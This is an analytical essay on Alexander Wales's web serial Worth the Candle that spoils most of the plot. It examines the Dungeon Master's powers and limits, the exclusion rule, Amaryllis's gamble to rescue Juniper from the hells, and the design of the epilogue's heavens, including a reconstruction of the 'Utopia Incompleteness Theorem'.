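# Alexander Wales's Worth the Candle: the Dungeon Master and the design of a utopia

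## What is Worth the Candle?

*Worth the Candle* is a fantasy web serial by Alexander Wales about Juniper Smith, a teenager from Kansas who wakes up on Aerb, a world made out of his own tabletop role-playing games. In such games, one player, the Dungeon Master, describes the world and decides what happens in it, while each of the others plays a single character. Juniper had this role on Earth, but on Aerb it belongs to an all-powerful being whom he also calls the Dungeon Master. By the end, Juniper has become a god himself and has designed a set of heavens for everyone. The rest of this report gives away that ending and most of the plot twists leading to it.

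### Publication

Wales posted the first chapters in July 2017 under the pen name cthulhuraejepsen. The serial was free to read on Archive of Our Own, which mostly hosts fan fiction, and Royal Road, which mostly hosts original serials; HPMOR Podcast's *Chapters 34-36* refers listeners to both. Goodreads dates the last numbered chapter, 246, "Reflection at the End", to 17 July 2021. An epilogue followed. TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues storytelling conventions, says the whole work was completed in August 2021 and lists 1,654,265 words in 254 chapters, presumably counting the parts of the epilogue separately. People usually round the length down to 1.5 million words, as does *my favorite depiction of utopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong that adapts the epilogue for people who have not read the rest. Even 1.5 million words is well over twice the length of *War and Peace*.

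Wales also wrote some extras. In *The Council of Arches* (2018), the characters play a tabletop game of their own. A 2020 Christmas special is outside the main continuity. Two guides to the setting came out in 2019 and 2023, and the second describes sixty-seven of Aerb's disaster zones.

The commercial edition began in 2022. Fantastic Fiction's *Alexander Wales* lists *Through Adversity* and *Trust and Consequences* for that year and *Building Strongholds* for 2023. Podium Entertainment's page for the first audiobook, *Through Adversity*, advertises more than three million views on Royal Road. The fourth audiobook, Wales's *The Infinite Library* (2025), runs for 22 hours and 37 minutes. Goodreads lists a further volume of 834 pages, published in March 2026. Its blurb describes Juniper enrolling at a school of magic, which happens somewhere in the middle of the story, so the ending is still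 available only in the web version.

Wikipedia's *Draft:Alexander Wales* singles out *The Metropolitan Man* among Wales's other fiction. It retells Superman from the point of view of Lex Luthor, who is trying to work out what anyone could do about a being strong enough to end the world.

### Rational fiction

Both stories belong to rational fiction, in which characters solve problems by reasoning from consistent rules that the reader also knows. The best-known example is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. A Bulgarian reviewer on Goodreads calls *Worth the Candle* perhaps the most prominent representative of the style, and says that in such stories the author explains in detail why things happen and the heroes mostly make considered decisions. If the rules are fair, readers can try to solve the problems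 before the characters do. The notes to that HPMOR Podcast episode, for example, link to a set of plot predictions headed "Everything is a Clue".

TV Tropes describes one sequence that shows what the story is like. Juniper has a magic tattoo that makes him and his party immune to damage for six seconds. He then finds that if he temporarily raises his skill in still magic to its maximum, he can hold any temporary effect in place for as long as he stays awake, so the immunity can last a day. The obvious next step is a second tattoo that temporarily removes the need for sleep, because he could hold that effect in place too and make both effectively permanent. He gets the tattoo, and tattoo magic immediately stops working.

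An exclusion is a rule of Aerb, the story's world, by which a magic or technique stops working everywhere except in one confined zone. Exclusions tend to strike whatever is about to become too powerful. They are consistent enough for the characters to plan around, but they also look a lot like a games master telling a player who has been too clever that the trick no longer works. Much of the book comes out of the tension between the fixed rules that rational fiction requires and Wales's choice of a world whose owner can change them.

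### Juniper on Earth

According to the publisher's account in Goodreads' *Worth the Candle Series*, Juniper started filling notebooks with invented worlds at nine, and over eight years he tried them out on his friends in twice-weekly games. In chapter 80, "The Princess and the Pea", he explains that when things went badly with his parents, at school or with friends, he could always work on a world.

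Then his best friend, Arthur Blum, died, and Juniper took his grief out on other people. In chapter 119, "Depths", as quoted on the Alexander Wales Wiki, he admits that he laid claim to the grief at everyone else's expense. When his friend Tiff tried to tell him that she was in pain too, he told her it was nothing compared to what he felt. He also hurt Maddie, the younger sister of his friend Craig. In chapter 120, "Deceptions", Craig calls him a cancer on everyone around him, and Juniper more or less agrees.

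The games turned nasty too. One of Juniper's last campaigns, "A Manxome Foe", ended with a villain named Fel Seed whom he had deliberately made unbeatable. A player rolled a perfect twenty with a legendary sword, but the blow did nothing because Juniper had decided that Fel Seed had made the sword. Flashbacks to these sessions run throughout the serial and matter to the plot because everything Juniper invented in that period turns out to exist on Aerb.

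### Aerb and the game layer

Juniper is passing notes in an English class when he wakes up on a plane. A moment later he falls out of it into the Risen Lands, an exclusion zone full of walking dead. He has to destroy their hearts to stop them because shooting them in the head does nothing, a twist he once put into a game to catch out his players. He also recognizes two names in an old newspaper, the Cradle King and the Barber's Edict. Other things are unfamiliar. Aerb's technology is roughly at a 1920s level, and in Alexander Wales Wiki's *Twenty Questions*, he and a princess misunderstand each other for a while about computers, who on Aerb are women trained in mathematics.

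Aerb is a dreadful place to live. Anyone who dies there goes to one of nine thousand hells and suffers forever, however well they behaved, unless somebody extracts and destroys their soul in time. As far as anyone can tell, there is no heaven. The Second Empire, a past regime, tried to maximise the general good by any means available, including soul magic, which reads and edits a person's traits and values. The population fell by almost seven billion before the regime collapsed. TV Tropes notes that Juniper, who will later have charge of everything, is regularly tempted to repeat the regime's mistakes.

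Juniper also sees a game layer over this world that nobody else can see. When he closes his eyes for three seconds, a character sheet appears, with scores for his body, mind and social ability and a list of skills. Messages appear in front of him to announce quests and achievements. He also learns at superhuman speed. For example, his first successful parry unlocks the skill of parrying.

Wales used to describe the serial as a "LitRPG portal fantasy", meaning a story with explicit game statistics whose hero comes from our world. Plenty of web fiction uses such statistics, usually as a treat for the hero and the reader. Wales explores what it would be like to have them. The scores change Juniper, the hero. In chapter 2, "Thickenings", he recalls a friend's joke that somebody had picked "default" for every option when creating him; by chapter 128, "An Open Book", a stranger calls him hulking.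 If points can change his body, they can also change his mind and his values, and he has no independent way to check whether they have. Each new level also brings a stronger rush of pleasure than the last, and he becomes something like an addict.

The layer also scores how loyal his companions are to him and grants powers as the score rises. Juniper hates this because it makes it hard to tell whether anyone likes him. He is frightened when one companion deliberately makes herself more loyal to get the benefit.

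### The companions

That companion is Amaryllis Penndraig, the princess from the conversation about computers. She is the first person Juniper meets on Aerb, and early on she is ready to sacrifice him to improve her own chances. She becomes the party's planner and, by the end, his wife. Fenn, a funny and thin-skinned half-elf archer, is his first girlfriend on Aerb. They are bad at being a couple. In chapter 116, "Therapy", another member of the party has to explain to them that Fenn wants Juniper to do things unasked, even when she has told him not to, and that he is not good at recognizing this. Fenn later dies and is gone for about half the book, which she complains about in the epilogue.

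Grak is a dwarf who makes magical wards and who left home to escape an arranged marriage. Valencia, who provides the therapy, spent most of her life as a body for demons to possess, until she gained the power to possess them instead and began killing them. The game layer cannot process her and labels her with the error message programmers get when a reference points to nothing. Raven is a librarian, more than five centuries old, who travelled with Aerb's most famous king and loved him without telling him. She looks and talks much like Maddie. The locus is a living piece of land and the source of a druid's magic. She takes the form of a very large deer and does not speak.

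In chapter 95, "Time Enough", Amaryllis lists the murdered parents, broken homes and exiles, and calls the pattern "Joonbait", a word she borrows from Fenn. Somebody has apparently chosen these people to suit Juniper's tastes. The party uses observations like this to develop its theory of the narrative, their name for the story they believe the Dungeon Master is shaping around them. Amaryllis comes to treat it as a force to account for in her plans.

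### Arthur, who was Uther

The famous king is Uther Penndraig, who united many of Aerb's nations in the First Empire and disappeared five hundred years before Juniper arrives. Nobody found a body, so he is still legally king of Anglecynn, and his heirs, including Amaryllis, can only be princes and princesses. Juniper gradually works out that Uther was Arthur, his friend who died in Kansas less than a year ago. Arthur came to Aerb centuries in the past and lived out a heroic career there.

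Arthur's life as Uther was miserable. He had the adventure that fantasy heroes are supposed to want, but he could not stop, because a new plot began whenever he resolved one. He always won eventually, but the people close to him, especially his lovers, often died.

Juniper comes to think that Uther vanished while trying to get home to Earth by way of the Long Stairs, a passage inside Fel Seed's exclusion zone. To follow him, the party has to get past Fel Seed, whom Juniper designed to be unbeatable. TV Tropes reads most of the later villains as Juniper's individual faults, monstrously exaggerated. In this reading, Doris Finch, who has copied herself about nine million times and fights a permanent war against her copies, represents his habit of hurting himself, and Fel Seed represents his wish to lash out. Juniper has usually overcome the fault by the time he reaches the villain, but the damage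 the villain has done remains.

Juniper dies before he can reach the stairs, and goes to the hells. Amaryllis spends some three years getting him out, even though it is a basic fact of Aerb that nobody leaves the hells by any means. She succeeds with a gate in the lowest hell and an antimatter bomb on Fel Seed's city. Because of the bomb, the rest of the world loses its rune magic. In a letter that Juniper reads only in the epilogue, she concedes that the risk "makes no sense on the object level". She had only his word that the Dungeon Master had once hinted Juniper might become a god if he reached the end of the game, and her own sense of how such stories go. She expected to be killed off for taking the risk, but she survived. When Juniper brings this up over breakfast in heaven, she says she would rather not find out whether she had made the wrong decision and been rewarded anyway.

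They find Uther on the Long Stairs, unhappy and no longer sure that anything around him is real. They do not bring him back. Juniper says goodbye to him, but Raven never quite gets the chance. Juniper then goes on to the Dungeon Master and the promised godhood. He plans the heavens while the world is frozen around him, then splits off a version of himself without the divine memories to live in them.

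### The title

The old saying "the game is not worth the candle" comes from the days when card players had to pay for their light, which could cost more than they stood to win. Juniper uses the phrase in chapter 35, "Friendship is Magic", in a speech that the Alexander Wales Wiki reproduces. He tells whoever runs Aerb that the game will be "worth the candle" only if it meets his terms. He wants the people in it to be real enough that he cannot tell the difference, he wants to look for gaps in the world and find that its maker thought of everything, and he wants Arthur back at the end.

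Juniper wants a world without visible seams, as readers of rational fiction do, and he mostly gets one, since Aerb holds up under a lot of scrutiny. His demand for people who pass as real becomes awkward when he starts making worlds himself, because he staffs his heavens with actors who pass perfectly and feel nothing. He gets Arthur back for one meeting. Amaryllis tells him afterwards that she had long suspected the story was about letting go, which Juniper had not noticed.

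*Worth the Candle* is also the title of a book inside the story. The Dungeon Master wanted a written account of Juniper's adventures, and in the epilogue that account is circulating among the people who appear in it. Valencia is afraid to open it, Fenn is waiting for a rewrite in which she is dead for less of the time, and Amaryllis has read it and thought it was okay.

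## What can the Dungeon Master do, and what limits him?

Juniper speaks to the Dungeon Master several times. According to TV Tropes, when the Dungeon Master reintroduces himself, Juniper beats his avatar to death while accusing him of being directly responsible for all the suffering on Aerb. This doesn't stop the Dungeon Master, who returns for their next conversation.

### The conversations

In these talks the Dungeon Master claims to be hands-off most of the time. He warns Juniper that there are no safeguards and that he will let Juniper die if he fails. He admits to making Juniper a love interest for each of his companions, and to designing Amaryllis to be as attractive to Juniper as possible. He thinks the story has far less weight than the party's theory of the narrative assumes, though Amaryllis relies on that theory even more after Fenn's death.

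Some of the Dungeon Master's interventions are more like a referee's rulings. He agrees when the party decides to help Doris Finch, contrary to the text of the quest. For some disputes, he and Juniper call in the Layman, whose only job is to judge whether something counts. Before Juniper's death, the Dungeon Master also hints at godhood.

The last conversation comes after the Long Stairs. According to TV Tropes, the Dungeon Master eventually explains that he made Juniper to explore his own character. Juniper is a foil for him, and they are alike enough to make the comparison worthwhile. The Dungeon Master is therefore in roughly the same position as Wales, an author with a character based partly on himself. The hint about godhood also turns out to be true.

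### Limits and house rules

The serial's ending makes it very hard to maintain that the Dungeon Master is bluffing about his omnipotence. Once Juniper is a god, he can see all of Aerb, including its distant past and possible futures, and the Dungeon Master presumably had that kind of power if he could hand it over. Before the ending, readers could reasonably doubt how powerful he was. A fan theory on TV Tropes' *WMG / Worth the Candle* holds that he is bluffing, that he is another form of Fel Seed, and that he knows when exclusion has happened but doesn't control it.

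He can also make a world with a misleading past, so the people of Aerb can't learn much about him by digging. In Wales's guide to the setting, which the Alexander Wales Wiki reproduces at length, the usual date for the start of the world is about thirty thousand years before the First Empire. But Juniper notices that the animals and geography look much older, and the city of Cidium claims to be millions of years old, with some independent support.

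Nothing in the ending points to a hard limit on what the Dungeon Master can do to Aerb, and he seems to have chosen the rules he has. He mostly stays out of the way, lets the Layman rule on disputes, and usually provides a cause inside the world for whatever the story requires. For example, Amaryllis looks exactly like Uther's daughter Dahlia. Uther reasonably takes this for a plot thread meant to tempt him into staying, but in the epilogue Juniper also finds an ordinary explanation. Dahlia once destroyed a cult that had learned to overwrite the souls of children before their conception. In old age, afraid of dying, she went back to its laboratory and used the method herself. There were hundreds of copies of her over five centuries, so if Amaryllis had died, the Dungeon Master would have had others to use.

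What the Dungeon Master wants also limits him. If he made Juniper to find out something about himself, he can only arrange Juniper's circumstances, because he would learn nothing by dictating what Juniper does.

### Exclusion

Exclusion does more than any other rule to keep Aerb intact. It happens when somebody discovers a spell, a technology or a combination of the two that could end the world or badly upset it. The power then works only within a zone, usually the place of the discovery, and sometimes only one person there can still use it. Outside the zone, the whole school of magic usually stops working too, even if millions of people depended on it. The people inside have to live with the consequences of the power that remains.

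Doris Finch learned to copy herself when she was nine. That had to stop somewhere, because if every copy also copied herself, after thirty-four rounds there would be more of her than the seventeen billion people who lived on Aerb at its height. Exclusion confined her and her power to one zone.

The exclusion did nothing for the people inside, who are all Doris. When she copies herself, whatever she is carrying is copied too, but the copied belongings vanish after twenty-four hours while the new Doris remains. The first copy therefore ended up naked, the original mocked her and refused her food or clothes, and the copy killed the original. The killing has continued since. The easiest way to get a meal is to make another Doris in a death trap. Because they have an endless supply of blood, some of them have worked out parts of blood magic, and eventually they open a portal to a plane of blood.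 Exclusion confines a dangerous power to one place, but the power can still grow there.

Exclusion also doesn't reliably stop every invention that could end the world, so the librarians of the Infinite Library, where Raven works, suppress some themselves. They have foreknowledge of timelines in which these inventions end the world. In one, broadcast television puts Aerb in touch with an entity that persuades people to sacrifice most of the population to it.

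Exclusions may follow a law of nature, or the Dungeon Master may step in each time. The guide to Aerb says that they began around the time Uther first appeared, after nearly thirty thousand years in which civilizations rose and fell without them. Since they began when the first clever player arrived, the rule behind them looks like one made for players. On the other hand, Juniper seems to regard most exclusions as impersonal, because he singles one out as an exception. In the year 324 of Uther's calendar, an exclusion called Manifest swallowed the capital of the Second Empire and almost all of its leaders, even though the Empire had banned research within five hundred miles of the city to prevent that. Juniper writes that he is giving this one "the stink eye". It may not matter much whether the Dungeon Master steps in each time, since whoever wrote the rule is responsible for what it does.

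### What the story costs

An optimizer is an agent that steers the world towards whatever best meets its goal. The Dungeon Master fits that description fairly well if his goal is a good story about Juniper. Such an optimizer can make people suffer without hating them. Their suffering doesn't count against its goal and often helps, because something has to go wrong in a story.

The hells are the obvious test of what the Dungeon Master can do and what limits him. A dead person arrives in a random hell, most likely about five hundred down. Scholars on Aerb long thought that bad people went to the lower hells, until intensive studies showed otherwise. Flesh grows back in the hells, but the main result is that it can be eaten again. Anyone who dies in a hell falls further, by about the same distance on average, and everybody ends up in the lowest one, the Omega Hell, because death is impossible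 there. Even commenting purely as a worldbuilder, Juniper calls the arrangement complete overkill and says one hell would have been just as terrifying.

He is right, and this is a serious problem for any defence that appeals to the story, because most of the damned never come near the plot. In chapter 35 Juniper asked for people real enough that he couldn't tell the difference, and props that felt nothing would have satisfied him. The Dungeon Master made people able to suffer anyway, perhaps because a world full of props was not the story he wanted. The infernals, the devils and demons who run the hells, are a little too close to the position of a storyteller. According to TV Tropes, they understand morality perfectly well and torture people because their lives are otherwise grey and boring.

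The Dungeon Master defends himself mainly by saying that he leaves the world alone. That defence works for things people on Aerb chose for themselves, such as the wars and the purges, but not for the hells, which nobody there chose. It is also hard to reconcile with how he treated Arthur. When Arthur first arrived, he refused to play the game and joined a travelling theatre. The Dungeon Master "responded accordingly", in the words of TV Tropes, and Arthur became Uther after all. As Arthur came to recognize the cycles he was living through, he grew increasingly brutal to the people around him. He then spent almost five hundred years stuck halfway down the Long Stairs. He became young again, lost his memories and went home to Earth only after he had served his purpose.

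Amaryllis doesn't believe this was negligence. She reasons that an all-powerful being doesn't let his hero become miserable by accident, so the Dungeon Master must have wanted Arthur unhappy, or at least thought it appropriate. She seems right that he wasn't careless, but her explanation makes him look worse.

There is also some evidence that the Dungeon Master cares about more than drama, since he lets the party help Doris and gives everyone a good ending. Juniper has softened towards him by then. Over breakfast in heaven, he says that he doesn't love the Dungeon Master, but that it is hard to hate someone too much if you can see yourself in him.

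### Juniper as an optimizer

Juniper also does some optimizing. When he gains a level, he gets points to spend on his character sheet, where each broad category, such as physical or social ability, contains three narrower scores. The Alexander Wales Wiki's *Game layer* explains that one point raises a single narrow score by one, while two points raise the category and everything in it by one. Ten points can therefore add ten to one score or five to each of the three, for a total of fifteen. Raising the whole category gives the larger total, but a specialist will always be better at his one thing.

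Juniper goes for breadth in both fighting and magic. He knows this is far from the best way to play but keeps doing it because he usually chooses in a hurry. Early on, he burns his own bones for magical power because he has no others available, which saves his life but leaves him much more fragile.

Juniper can raise his mental scores as high as he likes, but beyond a certain point they only improve things like recall and concentration. They don't make him wiser about what to do, so he can't become clever enough to outthink the Dungeon Master by spending points.

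The game's scores are a poor guide to what Juniper wants. The game offers an achievement for having sex with all seven companions, which disgusts him. One setting would kill him automatically if he suffered a fate worse than death, and he turns it off at once because he has no idea who decides what qualifies. He does best with Doris, when he ignores the quest text and talks to her.

Some things on Aerb can't survive this sort of attention. The locus can do almost anything as long as nobody tries to systematize her magic, and she can even block Fel Seed's supposedly unblockable powers for a while. But measuring druidic magic destroys it. The Second Empire studied the loci so thoroughly that it wiped out all but this one, mostly by accident. It also ended traditions that turned out to have some use. Its defenders say that disease and a deliberate policy of lower birth rates account for much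 of the fall in population. That is a fair correction to the death toll, but it is still rather alarming for an empire to decide how many people there should be.

### Guessing at a stronger mind

Amaryllis never meets the Dungeon Master, although she prays to him almost every night. She has to use the world he made and what Juniper tells her to work out what he wants. She starts by assuming that he is Juniper, or someone very like him, but older, and asks what might have happened to Juniper after high school. She guesses that he is a man in his thirties who went to college and perhaps once knew a woman like her, whom he never quite understood. She suspects that the story is about letting go, because of the nostalgia all over Aerb and the state Arthur was in.

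She keeps this from Juniper. She thinks that telling him would interfere with the story if the theory was right, and that if telling him made no difference, the theory was probably worthless. "There was no upside", she says afterwards. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that Juniper would have behaved better if he had known. But she is right that her guesses are part of the story she is trying to predict. The Dungeon Master can presumably see them, and a storyteller may well enjoy thwarting a character who thinks she has worked out the plot.

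The party can also take nearly any event as confirmation of this theory, whether it is a coincidence or has a dull mechanical explanation. The Dungeon Master gives most of his devices a cause inside the world, so the party can't tell an arranged event from an ordinary one by looking at how it came about.

### Amaryllis's gamble

The letter that Juniper reads at breakfast is the best record of how she plans. She wrote it about a month before the rescue, when he had been dead for almost three years, and expected him to read it after her own death. Her research into getting someone out of the hells had failed, like everyone else's, so she turned to the Outer Reaches, a realm of concepts. Its inhabitants, the schlossvolk, love stories and insert things into Aerb to serve them. The easiest way in was to be famous enough to exist as an idea in people's heads. "Funny how that worked out", she writes,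 because she happened to have a near-monopoly on Aerb's new television industry.

She temporarily became one of the schlossvolk and put an exit in the Omega Hell. Because she thought the escape had to be dramatic and require a sacrifice, she decided to go down there herself and offer her own life. The antimatter bomb was for Fel Seed's city. She planned to try other ways to kill Juniper or "unbottle" him from a great distance first, but she doubted that they would work. A soul sealed in glass doesn't go to the hells, where the exit was, so presumably she had to free him in order to send him there. She built the bomb with rune magic and was almost certain that using it would cause an exclusion, which it did.

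She worries throughout the letter that she is causing what she predicts. While negotiating with the current empire, she found that some parties wanted looser rules on void tools, which draw a world-eating creature called the Void Beast towards Aerb. Then a void factory exploded and the danger grew faster than anyone expected. She can't tell whether her dealings had anything to do with it. She also can't tell whether she is going to die because the story requires it or because she has carefully arranged her own death. She tries to correct for this by playing as Juniper does, as if there were no narrative and only the facts in front of her mattered, but she admits that she doesn't always manage it.

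Did she reason well? The most natural defence is a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that Juniper becomes a god if she uses the bomb, *q* the chance if she doesn't, *G* the value of a god who would empty the hells, and *L* the loss of rune magic. The gamble is worth taking if

(*p* − *q*) × *G* > *L*.

*G* is enormous because it covers nearly everyone who has ever died on Aerb, for eternity, so even a small difference between *p* and *q* would be enough. Amaryllis rightly considers *q* too. She asks what happens if they leave him there, and sees little hope beyond the chance that he escapes by himself.

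This calculation would justify almost anything on behalf of anyone who says he might become a god, so the argument depends on the evidence for *p*. She fairly lists that evidence: Juniper has remarkable skills, he knows things he shouldn't, and his companions gain powers. This shows that somebody has singled him out, but not that whoever did so keeps promises, and a storyteller has an obvious motive to tempt him with a prize. Her belief that the Dungeon Master resembles Juniper isn't very reassuring either, because Juniper rigged the fight against his last great villain so that his friends would lose.

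Her success doesn't settle the question. She was right about the bomb, the exclusion and the gate, but these were mostly things she did herself. Her predictions about how the story would go on its own were poor. She expected the whole party to die fighting Fel Seed, the infernals to invade, and herself to be dead by the end. Afterwards she explains her survival by saying that her death would have overshadowed the meeting with Uther, and that a god could have reversed it anyway. But she also says it would have been narratively appropriate for Juniper to die at that stage, so the theory could also have fit a very different ending.

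In an ordinary world, a gamble that succeeds is at least weak evidence that the odds were decent. Here the Dungeon Master controlled the result. He could have made her gamble succeed because he liked her, or because he had already settled on a happy ending, and he could have done the same for a much worse plan. Her calculation is a better defence of her than the outcome, but it is only as sound as her trust in someone she had never met. She also staked everyone's rune magic, and told only a small circle of people.

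The assistants in heaven could examine her mind and tell her how good the decision was, given what she knew. She says it is tempting to claim that any perfectly rational person would have done the same, but that another version of her with the same facts might have chosen differently. She adds that part of her reason may just have been love. She decides not to pursue the question. Juniper tells her he isn't upset that she put the world in danger, since it worked in the end, and then feels that there is an objection he isn't making.

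## How does the ending build a utopia?

The old world ended the day before that breakfast. By then Juniper had become the Authority, the single godlike mind that now runs reality. HPMOR Podcast's *Not Everything Is A Clue* lists chapter 247, "The End of the World", as the opening of the epilogue. Most of the chapter is conversations between ordinary people and Transition Services, the avatars through which the Authority explains the new world. In one, a farmer is weeding his fields when a woman with a clipboard tells him that the world ended about ten minutes ago and that he never has to work again.

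### Values and consent

An avatar says the Authority's chief values are happiness, freedom and informed consent. The Authority also tries to preserve "some basic throughlines of self-identity", which presumably stops it from making people happy by turning them into somebody else.

The utopia has no laws, only things the Authority will or won't do, and it mostly judges each case on its merits. But it has committed itself to a few rules without exceptions, because people who had seen one exception would always worry about the next. For instance, it never lies and never feels emotion, so when a woman asks her new assistant whether he enjoys sex with the people he serves, he has to tell her he doesn't.

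The Authority doesn't read minds without permission. Until somebody agrees, it tries to guess no more from their face and posture than an ordinary person could. It can't predict the future well without knowing what people think, so it can't settle the final shape of the heavens until enough of them have agreed. It asks only when it expects a yes, which is polite but means that the people most likely to object are never asked.

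The Authority makes exceptions to the requirement for consent. An avatar appears in a children's ward and cures everyone before they notice her, then tells the children to let her know if they would like to be ill again. The Authority treats agreement as self-evident in such cases. It also teleports a university lecturer's students out of his classroom without asking, on the grounds that they can't give informed consent until someone has informed them. This is a weaker reason for moving the students than for talking to them.

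### Assistants and 'spians

Everyone gets a personal assistant, a small thread of the Authority. It argues for its owner's interests, runs errands and tells the truth, and it can change its looks and personality or stay out of sight. It will do almost anything that doesn't hurt other people too much. For example, it would deliver a letter telling someone that the sender dislikes them, although the recipient's assistant could screen it out. Assistants are also the main defence against con artists, since tricking people is one of the few ways left to harm them.

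'Spians, short for thespians, are actors run by the Authority. They behave like people but feel nothing. They never hurt anyone, and they admit what they are if asked. They can provide company or sex, and they take the place of people who leave the old world.

### The levels of heaven

People can stay in the old world. A farmer there still owns his land, though it has value only to him, because the Authority can make as much land as anyone wants. The Authority runs all the institutions, about as well as competent mortals would, and prevents natural disasters. Otherwise it stays away unless somebody summons it, and it refuses most requests.

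Someone who stays because he distrusts the new world ends up in one of its most artificial places, because almost everyone else is leaving. The lecturer can keep his class at its old size, but about forty percent of it would already be 'spians. The avatar predicts that eighty percent of his students will have gone to the heavens by the end of the conversation. Even the animals are 'spians, because the Authority has moved the real ones to heavens of their own.

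One man who hates this idea chooses the lowest heavens instead. The Authority helps people settle there but supplies nothing afterwards, and real people do all the work. The animals are real too, with some alterations. People can get hurt, hurt each other and die. They can withdraw their consent to pain at any moment and for any reason, but then they have to leave, and may lose a home and a community. The Authority could make them invulnerable and let them stay, but then their neighbours would no longer have the world they chose.

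In the middle heavens, people have complete control over their bodies and plenty of food and entertainment, while their work still has some value. If nobody wants to run a restaurant, the Authority runs one. In the high heavens, the Authority will also paint people's pictures for them and enhance their minds. A student cramming in her dorm room immediately asks to be smarter, wiser, prettier and fluent in every language, and becomes one of the first people to live there. Valencia lives there too, and has raised her intelligence "a bit".

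People choose a level of heaven with their assistant's advice, and nobody guards the gates. The Authority fits each heaven to the people in it, with some limits on movement so that newcomers don't spoil it for the residents. But an avatar concedes that the Authority chose the word "high" to influence people toward those levels, because it thinks most of them will be happier there.

### Bringing back the dead

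A mother who has prayed for her dead son for three years demands him back. The avatar tells her that the Authority must first establish that his return would be a net good. It has to talk to his father, his friends and the extended family, and it can't save time by reading their minds. It estimates that this will take three hours. She doesn't want to wait, so the Authority skips her to the end, and her son is standing there as he was on the day he died.

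This is about as easy as such a case can be, and it still takes a small inquiry. The avatar doesn't list the son among the people to consult, which is odd in a system built on consent, though the son may count as one of those involved. Other requests evidently go less well. About a year later, when Fenn asks her friends for the least awesome things about heaven, Raven immediately names the restrictions on resurrection.

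Bringing people back to life can also restart old quarrels. Grak's home, the dwarfhold of Darili Irid, is now in the lower heavens, and its people are alive again after several years dead. His father promptly asks him to come home and take his place there, and Grak refuses, as he has before.

### Making new people

The man who hates 'spians also works out that no woman in the old world will get pregnant unless she petitions the Authority. He asks whether that violates people's autonomy and free will, and the avatar says it does.

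Her defence is that nobody can consent to being born, and that children can't give informed consent for years afterwards. In the old world, many of them grew up sick, ignorant or abused. The Authority therefore allows a birth only when it expects it to be good for both parents and child, and it will take children from their parents if they would be better off apart. She points out that governments already do this and make more mistakes.

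Consent alone can't justify this policy. If a child's inability to agree were decisive, the Authority would have to forbid every birth, and it doesn't. Some of the low heavens even have accidental pregnancies. The policy must depend mostly on the forecast of the child's welfare. The same goes for the rule on creating people from nothing, which requires the Authority to build them to consent to their own creation. That condition is easy to meet when the Authority designs the mind that has to agree.

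The policy would be especially hard on the tuung, a froglike people on Aerb. According to TV Tropes, they believe that any existence, even in the hells, is better than none, and that they should have as many children as possible. It's hard to see how the Authority could let the tuung live by that doctrine and also review their births.

### Punishment

Another man learns that somebody who badly wronged him will get a heaven too. The Authority doesn't think anyone deserves punishment. It will stop the offender from doing more harm and try to correct whatever in his personality led to it. It also offers to help the victim with his rage, and if the victim likes, he can have a 'spian of the offender to beat, torture or murder.

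The victim asks whether the offender could order a copy of him. The offender couldn't, because the Authority considers people's rights over their own image and sets a high bar for overriding them. The victim calls this "selective laws", and he has a point, because although the Authority doesn't hurt wrongdoers, it gives them less protection than their victims.

He accepts the 'spian and thinks he may be more reasonable once he has beaten it to death. That may work if he wants to feel that he has hit back. If he wants the offender to suffer for what he did, beating the 'spian doesn't help, because the offender is somewhere else, unharmed.

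### Why everything changes at once

The Authority can act quickly and still plan carefully. Juniper planned while the world was frozen, so nobody went hungry in the meantime. He unfroze a number of people to consult them.

When time starts again, a woman asks an avatar why the change couldn't have been gentler. He replies that easing people into heaven would also end their suffering slowly, which those who suffer most wouldn't want. When she suggests spreading it over a day or so, he says that this would cause more disorder. The Authority was always going to heal the sick, pull people out of jobs they hated, rescue abused children and start on the dead as soon as it could. Each of these upsets the institutions that everyone else relies on, so the old order would have collapsed anyway, with more confusion.

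The first half of this argument is very strong, but the second is weaker because the Authority uses 'spians to keep the old world running as people leave. It could have healed everyone on the first day, put 'spians into the empty jobs and left the money, companies and governments alone for a year. The best reply is probably that people would then have lived among actors before anyone explained it to them, or would have needed the same frightening conversation anyway.

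The speed does cause distress. The farmer takes three harvests a year from fields he has just spent months weeding, and he feels that his whole life has lost its point. The avatar tells him that his hard work and good character earn no particular reward, and that no one else will be punished. She then offers him several ways to deal with the sadness. The Authority adjusts the pace of each conversation and expects the world to take a few months to settle down.

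### The private worlds it rejected

The Authority could have chosen an easier design, which was to put each person in a private world filled with actors and never tell them. Everyone's spouse would have been loving and everyone's friends loyal. According to the epilogue, this design would have reduced suffering the most.

The Authority wasn't willing to do this because it thinks people have a right to know the truth, so they have to deal with each other. An avatar explains that people choose some of the pain left in the new world for themselves, and that a significant fraction of it comes from their relationships. Nobody controls anybody else, so people can still reject, neglect and disappoint one another. They also compete for attention. The Authority can warp space so that every restaurant is one step from the centre of town, but it can't fill them all with real customers.

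This is a major drawback, and it has no set end, since most people in the heavens never have to die. An optimizer meant only to minimize suffering would have built the private worlds.

People can ask the Authority to bind their minds so that they believe a 'spian's love is real, as long as the binding can be undone in some way. The private worlds would have imposed the same illusion on people who hadn't asked for it. Whether that difference is worth so much misery depends on how much you care that your friends exist, and the Authority can't answer that for everyone without favouring some people's values over others'.

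### The Utopia Incompleteness Theorem

Before it became a god, the Authority often thought utopia was impossible, because one person's utopia would always be someone else's dystopia. According to the epilogue, it later proved this and called the result the Utopia Incompleteness Theorem. The name presumably alludes to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of mathematical proof. The story doesn't give the proof, so the argument below is a reconstruction and not Wales's own.

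Take Grak and his father. Suppose that the father's life would be perfect only if Grak freely came home to live in Darili Irid, and that Grak's would be perfect only if he lived somewhere else. For each person *i*, let *U*ᵢ be the set of possible worlds in which *i* gets everything they want. A utopia for everyone would have to be a world that belongs to all of these sets at once. But Grak lives in Darili Irid in every world in his father's set, and in no world in his own, so

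*U*(father) ∩ *U*(Grak) = ∅.

Unlimited power lets the Authority pick any possible world, but if two people have incompatible requirements for a utopia, no possible world satisfies both. One such pair rules out a utopia for the whole population, and the population of Aerb and all its planes will contain a great many.

This argument supports a weaker claim than the slogan. It shows that somebody must go without something, but not that anybody has to live in a dystopia. Grak's father, for example, has his home and his people back and is merely disappointed in his son. The argument also doesn't show that utopias always conflict, since two people with compatible wishes could both have everything they want.

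Much of the design of the heavens is meant to make these conflicts rarer. People who disagree about how to live, but don't insist that others join them, can have separate heavens. People who want opposite roles can be recruited into the same heaven. A professional thief asks what is left to steal, and the Authority offers her a heaven with about a thousand willing participants. Some of them will be investigators, because it thinks she wouldn't enjoy stealing without the risk of being caught.

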